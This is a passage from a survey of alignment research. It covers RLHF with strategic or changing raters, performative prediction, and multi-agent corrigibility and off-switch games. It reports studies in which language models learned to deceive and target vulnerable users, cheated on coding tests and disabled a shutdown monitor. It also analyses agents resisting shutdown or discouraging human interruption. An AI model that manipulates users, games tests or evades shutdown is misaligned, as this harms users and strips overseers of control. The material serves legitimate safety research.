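Payments are another way to make lying costly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward raters for truthful reports even when no correct answer is available. Other schemes charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real applications and look for a method that doesn't need them.

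### Strategy-proof RLHF and its price

A method is *strategy-proof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that existing methods for combining diverse raters, including MaxMin-RLHF, lack this property. One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, and a terse one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters report honestly, the balanced answer wins with a total score of 1, against 0.75 for the terse one.

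If the first rater instead claims to value brevity at 0.6 and sources at −0.8, the combined weights become 0.6 and 0.2, and the terse answer wins by 0.45 to 0.40. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the group's welfare.

Removing every incentive for raters to misreport their preferences can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is closely related to Gibbard's 1978 result, to show that with k raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Such a method may have to follow one rater whom everyone else disagrees with, or choose between two answers that nobody likes.

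They found a better compromise under the extra assumption that a policy can adjust each relevant feature of its answers independently. Their algorithm fits a separate reward for each rater, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic reading of the data. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, since a rater who is already above it can't move it by going higher. Raters can still gain slightly by misreporting because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

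The algorithm approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof requires the median preference to approach the average as more raters join, which is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around a centre. This fails in the 70–30 example, where the median rater prefers A by 1 but the average preference is for B by 0.8, however many raters there are. Using a median means that raters gain nothing by exaggerating, but it also ignores the stronger preferences of people who really do care more.

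Wojtowicz and colleagues studied the simpler approach of picking a rater at random for each question and answering as that rater would. Raters always do best by answering honestly under this rule. Developers don't have to draw a rater each time, because a single model that varies its answers can reproduce the results exactly or as closely as they like. There is no limit to how much average welfare the rule can lose in the worst case, when a few people care strongly and most lean slightly the other way. The loss was limited in all four datasets they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

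They also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategy-proof when raters always choose the answer they prefer. Three raters could still change the winner by lying in the Borda example because the trained model there chooses answers differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the model chooses between two answers at a time and picks each about as often as raters did. A false vote for C over A then only makes the model give C more often when the choice is between those two, which the liar doesn't want. In the Borda example, the model gives the highest-scoring answer overall, so a false vote about C can help B. RLHF usually trains a model to produce high-scoring answers, so raters again have an incentive to lie.

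### Agreement, honest disagreement and strategy

When raters agree, the single-overseer assumption does no harm, and the standard results apply unchanged. Protecting against strategic raters can still weaken the error guarantee. If all k raters have the same preferences, the median algorithm's error bound is k times the bound for one rater. With ten raters, each would need to supply 100 times as many comparisons to match the one-rater bound, although the actual error may be smaller than the bound.

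| Method | Raters agree | Raters differ honestly | Raters are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward fitting | Learns the shared ranking, given enough data and a flexible enough model | Follows Borda count; matches average utility only under extra conditions | Misreporting can pay |
| Nash learning | Finds the shared favourite | Lowest possible worst-case loss from anonymous single comparisons; no protection for minorities | Misreporting can pay |
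| Floors for the worst-off | Finds the shared favourite | Protects everyone, if the developer knows their preferences and can meet the floor | No general guarantee; MaxMin-RLHF is open to manipulation |
| Median of separate rewards | Finds the shared favourite, but may need more data | Approaches the best average if the median rater is close to the average | Gains from lying are small and shrink with more data |
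| Randomly chosen rater | Finds the shared favourite | No limit on the worst-case loss; limited loss on four real datasets | Honesty is always best |

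## Does a learned reward hold up when the environment responds?

Even when raters agree and answer honestly, a reward model only records what they thought of certain outputs at a certain time. Three things can make that record misleading after deployment. The agent can change the people who judge it. Other agents can adapt, so behaviour that used to work stops working. And the new data developers collect for retraining come from a world the model has already altered.

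### Which version of a person should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover people who change. It adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule becomes P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the agent's action can alter the person as well as the world. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently, and someone has to choose which version's scores to use.

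Suppose an AI tutor gives a student two lessons and can either teach or flatter in each. The student values a lesson of teaching at 2 normally and at 5 when in a good mood. Flattery is worth nothing in itself, but it puts the student in a good mood for what comes next, either the second lesson or a final evaluation of the course. The table shows the total score for each plan.

| Plan | Judged by initial mood | Judged by mood during each lesson | Judged by final mood |
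|---|---|---|---|
| Teach, teach | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Flatter, teach | 2 | **5** | 2 |
| Teach, flatter | 2 | 2 | **5** |
| Flatter, flatter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each way of judging has a different best plan, and two of the three reward flattery. But in either mood the student would prefer two lessons of teaching, which is worth 4 in a normal mood and 10 in a good one, twice as much as any other plan. Flattery scores best in the last two columns only because they compare scores given in different moods.

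All three ways of judging resemble existing methods. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time use moment-by-moment judgements, because each click reflects what the user wants just then. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to final judgement, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises against it over long conversations uses initial judgement.

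Initial judgement can also reward a system for influencing a user's preferences. In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing some would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He scores each such recommendation at −100 before the change and +100 after it. Moment-by-moment judgement therefore favours converting him if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Initial judgement leaves him alone, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences. In that case, the best policy under initial judgement keeps him one and converts him back if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

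Relying on initial judgement can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

One possible remedy is to make the agent plan less far ahead. A tutor that plans only for the current lesson always teaches. Carroll and colleagues proved a partial converse for a simple class of models in which a person's preferences can change once, permanently. If the change would raise the person's long-run average score, an agent that maximises moment-by-moment scores and plans far enough ahead will cause it. But planning less far ahead can also mean ignoring later harm. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and only a system that plans ahead can take that loss into account.

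The paper also proposes a cautious rule called ParetoUD. It allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among these, it picks one where switching to another allowed policy can't raise one version's rating without lowering another's. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the student, the rule has the tutor teach twice. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either risked harmful influence or could be too cautious to be useful.

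*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study is better evidence of what such training rewards than of how often real people would be fooled.

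Ratings can also change when people's goals stay the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. This is reasonable, since a short path along a cliff edge is a good choice only for a robot that won't slip. But a system that seems more capable than it is could then win approval for riskier behaviour. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that people build their preferences through interaction, including with AI, so there is no single static objective to learn.

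### Stable and optimal predictions

A reward model predicts what people will choose, and a prediction can affect the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this. Let D(m) be the data that appear after a developer deploys model m. The theory distinguishes two goals:

- A model m is *stable* if no other model has a lower error on D(m). Retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.
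- A model m is *optimal* if its error on D(m) is at least as low as any other model's error on the data that the other model would produce.

The following example adapts one of theirs. A streaming service predicts the chance that a crime fan will choose a thriller tonight, and shows the fan that prediction. The true chance is 70% when the prediction is 50%, and it rises by 1 point for every 4 points added to the prediction. A model that predicts 70% therefore makes the true chance 75%. Retraining raises the prediction to 75%, which makes the true chance 76.25%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at the stable point, about 76.7%, where it matches the true chance.

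The optimal prediction is 90%, although only 80% of fans then choose a thriller. Its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. The prediction is 10 points too high, but it makes the fans more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. Minimising error can therefore reward a model for steering people. Neither optimality nor stability depends on whether the fans enjoy their evening.

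Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the streaming example, each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is strongly curved and not too sensitive to changes in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart without such conditions.

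Stability is also easier to check than optimality. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can test for stability by retraining a model on the data it produces, but confirming that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data each would produce.

If the feedback is too strong, retraining may never settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down the faster of two roads, which then becomes congested. If the app learns from that jam and everyone follows its new advice, the jam moves to the other road, and the next update moves it back.

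Retraining can also reinforce a mistake. Großmann cites research on predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018), which shows how police sent to an area can observe more crime there, leading the updated model to send even more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Großmann calls the corresponding problem in alignment "performative target shift", where an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it.

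### When rivals learn too

Competitors can make a reward model outdated even if the audience's tastes never change. Suppose 60 readers want politics and 40 want sport. Two news sites each cover one subject, and if they choose the same one, they split its readers equally. A reward model trained on readers' choices ranks politics above sport. That ranking is right for a site whose rival covers sport, since politics brings it 60 readers. If the rival switches to politics, the reward model still ranks politics first, even though politics now brings the site only 30 readers and sport would bring 40.

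Retraining helps if the sites take turns. If both start on politics and one moves to sport, neither then gains by switching. But if both retrain at once, both move to sport and get 20 readers each, then move back at the next update. They do badly even though they adapt, because each learns from a situation that the other is about to change. Littman's football policy, by contrast, won almost every game until an opponent trained against it, and then failed because it couldn't adapt.

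Competition can also change what a model learns to say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news articles, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who commented on both messages and chose between them. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

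The table shows results for the second version on new items. The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

| Task | Problem measured | Qwen win rate | Qwen messages with problem | Llama win rate | Llama messages with problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
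| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a social media post, a model changed a reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

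But some of the increases were small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, and its sales barely improved. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by averages of 18% and 19% of their original rates, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

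Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the sales result, but it doesn't show that real audiences reward falsehoods. El and Zou note that people with outside knowledge might penalise invented facts.

The experiment also tests only part of the argument about competition, because both messages in each training round came from the same model rather than from separate rivals with their own strategies. It does show that training on an audience's choices can reward dishonesty when the audience sees only the messages and can't check the facts. In Collina and colleagues' theorems, competition protects users because they can work out which AI model serves them best.

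### Does continual retraining already handle drift?

Developers can reply that the environment only needs to stay roughly constant between updates, because they can keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model. Retraining is a good answer to one problem that arises even if people never change. As training alters a model's answers, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the original model.

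*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the remedy over four rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model and optimising against it. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judge. The gap between the learned reward and the judge's scores shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some gap remained. Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original model each round worked best. When training continued from the latest model instead, the model often failed to recover from earlier mistakes.

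The simulated judge's preferences were fixed, so these results don't show whether retraining can keep up with changing preferences. Keeping every old comparison is sensible with a fixed judge, but some comparisons become misleading if preferences change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to preferences that change over time. Its method outperformed the standard one in synthetic tests where preferences drifted.

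Theory also supports retraining when change is slow. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that are partly a response to the model and partly the result of outside events:

Dₜ(m) = (1 − αₜ)D(m) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share at time t. The stable point can now move. Under assumptions similar to those of Perdomo and colleagues, the total extra error from retraining is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance from the stable point and the total distance the stable point moves. Retraining therefore works well when the stable point drifts slowly, but there is no useful guarantee when it keeps making large jumps. The condition on feedback is also easier to meet, because the feedback can be twice as strong if data that the model does not affect always make up at least half of the total.

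Tracking the optimal model is harder. Lee and Zrnic give a method that works under further assumptions, but it requires deploying slightly altered models to see how the data change, which means experimenting on users when the system affects their preferences.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists extensions of the theory to environments that respond gradually and to games, so a guarantee may still hold with more than one learner. But the usual results require feedback to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss. The loss of a large neural network generally doesn't have the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues assume, so their theorem doesn't directly cover RLHF.

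Outside data matter even more when users choose what the next model learns from. Suppose a model writes 60% of its headlines in style A and 40% in style B. Users see two headlines at a time and choose A 60% of the time when the styles differ. If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on only the chosen headlines, A's share rises to 65%, then 69%, and eventually approaches 100%, even though users' tastes never change. If half of the training data instead comes from a fixed collection with the original 60–40 split, A's share settles at about 65%.

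*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which users' tastes also move towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on output that users select, an item with a large enough initial advantage becomes the only thing the model produces, and users come to prefer it. If training also includes enough fixed reference data, the model and its users settle at the same outcome wherever they start.

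Having enough reference data can be a demanding condition. Wei and colleagues' general bound on how strongly one round's output affects the next is 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), where τ measures how sharply users favour items they score more highly. At τ = 1, the bound is about 139, so an argument based on it guarantees a single outcome only if user-selected output makes up less than about 0.7% of the training data. The bound is conservative, and much less reference data may be enough in practice, as in the headline example. The developer must also decide what goes into the reference data, and that choice influences where everyone's tastes end up.

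None of these guarantees establishes whether a change in preferences was good for the people concerned. As Carroll and colleagues point out, periodic retraining may not help Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more conspiracy theories in each round of feedback. The new reward model would describe his current preferences accurately. To find out whether the system caused them, the developer would need to estimate how Bob's views would have developed without it, for example by following similar people who don't use it. Such a comparison group may be hard to find for a chatbot that most people use.

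## Do agents that each accept shutdown accept it as a group?

If a learned reward is wrong or out of date, people need to be able to stop the system acting on it. Several designs give a single agent a reason to accept shutdown. In a group, that reason still has to hold given what the other agents might do.

### One agent and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. An agent is considering an action, such as installing a software update, but doesn't know what the action is worth to the human. Call that value u. The agent wants what the human wants, and it has three options:

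- *Act*: the payoff is u.
- *Switch itself off*: the payoff is 0.
- *Wait*: the payoff is u if the human approves the action and 0 if the human switches the agent off.

Suppose the update is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so acting is worth 1 on average. A human who knows the true value and never makes mistakes will approve only the good update, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better than both if the action could turn out either good or bad.

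Real people make mistakes, so the model gives the human a chance of approving:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

Here β measures how error-prone the human is. An action worth 1 has a 73% chance of approval when β is 1 and a 58% chance when β is 3. The human becomes always right as β approaches 0, and the chance of approval approaches 50% as β grows.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent should wait if its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It should wait exactly when

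|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Suppose μ is positive, so acting is better than switching off. Waiting gives a different result from acting only when the human refuses. A refusal loses u if the action was good and avoids a loss if it was bad, so the agent should wait if the average of u × P(refuse) is zero or less. The chance of refusal equals e^(−u/2β) divided by e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β). Multiplying a normal curve by the numerator rescales it and moves its mean to μ − σ²/(2β). The denominator is symmetric around zero, so dividing by it does not change the sign of the average. The average of u × P(refuse) therefore has the same sign as μ − σ²/(2β), and waiting is at least as good as acting when μ is no more than σ²/(2β). The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative μ, where the alternative to waiting is switching off.

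With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the limit is 2 when β is 1. The agent waits, because waiting is worth about 1.21 and acting is worth 1. When β is 3, the limit falls to 0.67 and the agent acts, because waiting is worth about 0.87 and acting is still worth 1. The agent defers only while it is unsure of the answer and expects the human to know better.

Whether a single agent accepts shutdown also depends on what the human knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent with private information may avoid shutdown even if it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. For example, it may do so because it knows that an odd-looking command is harmless but expects the human to block it. The single-agent result therefore holds only under certain conditions, even before other agents are considered.

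### When a group counts as corrigible

In the multi-agent game, all agents choose simultaneously whether to take their own action, wait or switch off. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. They consider only equilibria in which agents don't randomise.

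An earlier version of the paper illustrates the idea with two nations whose AI systems respond to cyber threats. Both systems detect a flaw in the world's undersea cable network. They can respond immediately or wait for their governments. Agrawal and colleagues give these payoffs, with nation A's first:

| | B acts | B waits | B off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
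| **A off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting, 4 by acting and 0 by switching off, so A is individually corrigible. The same is true of B. Both waiting is an equilibrium, because each gets 6 and a system that acted instead would get only 4. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because each gets 3 and a system that waited instead would get 2. There are no other equilibria. The group counts as incorrigible because both acting is an equilibrium, even though both nations would prefer the equilibrium in which both wait.

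This strict definition makes sense for a safety guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability q. Acting is then worth 3 + q and waiting is worth 2 + 4q, so A should wait if q is above one third, and act only if it is fairly sure that B will act first. But if waiting while the other acts were worth −10 instead of 2, A would need to be at least 87% sure that B would wait. In the story, developers assume the worst about their rivals, which makes waiting harder to justify.

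Agrawal and colleagues include the example for intuition and say that it doesn't directly fit their formal model. The two nations have different interests and separate overseers, and disagreements between overseers cause further problems. The formal model has one human, and every agent receives the same true payoff as that human, so if a group still fails, conflicting interests can't be the reason.

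### Corrigibility composes when values add

The formal model has two agents, A and B. A's action alone is worth u_A to everyone, and B's alone is worth u_B. Together they are worth f(u_A, u_B), where f is the *composition function*. When both agents wait, the human can choose neither action, one of them, or both, and is more likely to choose options with higher values. When B acts and A waits, the human decides only whether A's action also happens.

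Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that are corrigible individually are also corrigible together if f is the sum u_A + u_B. Each agent then does best by waiting, whatever the other does. If each strictly prefers waiting when alone, the only equilibrium in which neither randomises is for both to wait.

The proof relies on the human's choice depending on differences in value. Suppose B has already done something worth 5, and A's action is worth 2. The human then chooses between 5 and 7. The difference is 2, so at β = 1 the human has an 88% chance of approving, the same as if A were alone. B's action adds 5 to A's payoff whichever option A picks, so it can't affect A's choice. The argument works for any number of agents and any shape of belief. It would plausibly cover agents updating unrelated computers.

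### Corrigibility can fail when actions interact

If the actions interact, what matters to A is the difference its own action makes once B has acted:

z = f(u_A, u_B) − u_B

The *marginal contribution principle* states that A waits when B acts if and only if A's belief about z would make a lone agent wait. When values add, z is u_A, which gives the previous theorem.

Suppose the two actions together are worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so f = u_A + u_B + 0.15. With σ and β both equal to 1, a lone agent waits if its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 would therefore wait on its own. But if the other agent acts, the mean of z is 0.55, so the first agent acts too. If both agents expect 0.4 from their own actions, both acting is an equilibrium, even if they agree about everything.

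Agrawal and colleagues call the additive theorem "knife-edge" because slight departures from additivity break it. That is right for the theorem as a claim about every individually corrigible agent, but too pessimistic for many particular groups. In the example, acting beats waiting by only about 0.016, because the agent was already close to its limit. An agent with a mean of 0.2 would have a mean of 0.35 for z and would still wait. A developer who can show that interactions are small could therefore keep the guarantee by requiring agents to prefer waiting by a large enough margin.

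Larger interactions can produce a worse failure. In the paper's main example, two agents each control one of a firm's two possible advertising campaigns, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so f = 0.4u_A + 0.6u_B. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with σ = β = 1. The table shows what each agent expects to get, with A's estimate first.

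| | B launches | B waits | B off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, since 0.49 is more than 0.48, but the only equilibrium in the table is for both to launch. If B launches, A's marginal contribution is 0.4u_A − 0.4u_B, because A's campaign takes money from B's, which A expects to fail. This contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16, and A launches. The same calculation for B gives a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so B also launches. By their own estimates, both would do better if both waited. The result resembles a prisoner's dilemma, although the agents share the same true payoff and B would wait if it were sure that A would.

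This example depends on the agents continuing to disagree even though each knows what the other believes. If they pooled their evidence and came to expect the same value from both campaigns, the mean of z would be zero and each would wait even if the other launched. Agrawal and colleagues treat beliefs as fixed and leave learning and communication for later work. They also report failures with many other composition functions, so the problem is not limited to split budgets.

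A better overseer would also help. If β fell from 1 to 0.4, the limits in the advertising example would rise to 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, and each would wait even if the other launched. If the human knows the payoffs and always picks the best outcome still available, waiting is *weakly dominant*, meaning that no option beats it, whatever the other agent does and whatever f is. This holds even if the agents are uncertain about the payoffs, because waiting is at least as good for every possible payoff and therefore on average. Within this model, a group of individually corrigible agents can fail only because the human makes mistakes.

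The human may make mistakes more often as the group grows. If ten agents wait, the human faces 1,024 possible combinations of actions. If the actions' values add up, the human can judge each action separately, but if the actions interact, the human has to judge the whole combination. The model keeps β the same in both cases. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to call on a human whose capacity for oversight is limited, but it covers only one AI system and one human.

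### A better overseer can make agents less willing to ask

Better oversight doesn't always help when agents may have conflicting interests. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. The agents are unsure which game they are playing, and they believe the human will decide in their favour with probability p. A more reliable human (a higher p) makes them more willing to ask when neither agent's best action depends on the other's, but can make an agent less willing when they suspect that their interests conflict.

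Their game of conflict has the following payoffs, with agent A's first:

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A: right** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

Suppose both agents are certain that they are playing this game. For any p between 50% and 100%, it is an equilibrium for A to ask with probability p and B to ask with probability 2(1 − p). As A's chance of asking rises from 60% to 90%, B's falls from 80% to 20%, and the chance that both ask falls from 48% to 18%.

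A will randomise between asking and choosing left only if both are equally good for A. Asking is better for A than choosing left if B asks, but worse if B chooses right. A more reliable human makes asking more attractive to A, so B must ask less often to keep the two options equal.

This result is partly due to an unrealistic feature of the model. When the human is reliable, each agent expects the human's choice to give it the best payoff available to it. If both agents ask a perfectly reliable human, each therefore expects 4. The payoffs in every cell add up to 5, so no real overseer could give both agents 4, and the exact probabilities mean little. Still, the example shows that making an overseer more reliable doesn't guarantee that every agent will defer more.

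Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied a case in which one agent defends a computer network and can ask a human for advice, while an attacker doesn't know that the human exists. If the human always advises well, the defender asks whenever it is unsure which action has the higher payoff. This result extends to more attackers and more actions. The attackers don't adapt to the oversight, so the defender can treat them as part of a fixed environment.

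### Learning from other agents' interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about a switch. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a standard called *safe interruptibility* for single learners. Roughly, interruptions during training shouldn't stop the agent from learning the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

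*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes how one agent can learn to discourage the interruption of another, using the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash. Bob's car is trained to arrive quickly, so it learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to use his brakes even though they still work. This can happen even if each car's learning method is safely interruptible on its own.

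They proposed a two-part standard for groups. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from continuing indefinitely to try every action in every situation. Second, the chance of interruption must not affect how an agent updates its estimates, given the agents' current estimates and what that agent has just done.

Whether a group meets the standard depends on what its members can observe. *Joint-action learners* observe every agent's actions and estimate the value of each combination. If they explore enough, the property carries over from each agent to the group under ordinary Q-learning, because interruptions change how often a combination occurs but not what happens when it does.

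Interruptions can change what *independent learners*, agents that see only their own actions, learn. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. B currently prefers 1, but 20% of the time it explores by choosing at random, so A earns the reward 10% of the time when it chooses 0. If people interrupt B 90% of the time and make it choose 1, A's choice of 0 earns the reward only 1% of the time. A then lowers its estimate of the value of choosing 0, with no way of knowing that the interruptions are the cause.

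The remedy is to tell every agent when people interrupt any of them, and to have all the agents ignore those steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores the guarantee, but it could waste a lot of experience. If people interrupt each agent independently on 5% of steps, ten agents can use about 60% of their experience, and a hundred can use only about 0.6%.

The proofs cover agents that store their estimates in tables and can observe the full state of the environment, not neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that agents that predict one another's strategies may take interruptions into account when choosing actions, even if their estimates are unaffected. Language-model agents can plausibly make such predictions, so the proofs offer less reassurance about them.

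### Ranked objectives

The agents in the off-switch game wait because they expect a good result from waiting. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead makes waiting valuable in itself. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for the human, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for failing to wait, so the agent waits however error-prone it thinks the human is.

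This part of the design should extend to groups in the one-round game. Each agent's score for waiting depends only on its own choice, so waiting remains best whatever the others do, and everyone waiting is the only equilibrium. This requires weights that allow for the largest payoff at stake, which may be much larger when many agents act together.

The other objectives are harder to extend to a group. Nayebi's proofs concern one assistant and one human. Any sub-agents the assistant creates inherit its objectives, but agents from other developers don't. The objective of keeping the switch working doesn't clearly require an agent to intervene when someone else's agent disables a switch. Side effects that are negligible for one agent could also add up across thousands of them.

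Developers may also have reasons not to use the design. In the cyber crisis, a nation whose system always waits gets 2 if its rival acts, instead of the 3 it would get by acting too. But if the rival can verify that the system will wait, the rival does best by waiting as well, which gives it 6 instead of 4. An always-waiting system is therefore much more useful if outsiders can inspect it.

### Corrigibility transformation

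In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) modifies almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes, including shutdown. Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10 and must cross a tile where it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. It can take a detour, which lowers its total by 1, to press a button that blocks such requests. If the robot must obey requests, the direct route is worth 5 on average and the detour 9, so it presses the button.

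Hudson first lets the robot refuse requests without penalty. Refusing makes the direct route worth 10, so the robot gains nothing from the button. Hudson then scores each choice as if the robot will refuse, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. The direct route with acceptance scores 10.1 and the detour at most 9.1, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the modified goal in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed the cheating. When told how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the modified one. The modified goal changed how they responded to oversight but not their cheating, which still occurred in about 90% of cases.

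An extended version covers agents that the first agent creates. It penalises creating any agent that lacks the same property, and assumes the developer knows which actions would create one. Neither version covers unrelated agents. Suppose a warehouse robot depends on another robot's deliveries. The first robot's score ignores the effect of its own shutdown but still falls if somebody shuts down the other robot, so it may have a reason to stop people from pressing the other robot's switch. A developer could try giving the first robot an option to refuse shutdown on the other's behalf without lowering its score, and scoring it as though it had used that option, but Hudson's theorems don't show that this would work.

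### Agents with incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to do so. As Thorstad notes, Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Nayebi's design avoids the problem because its agent values waiting for its own sake, so that assumption doesn't hold.

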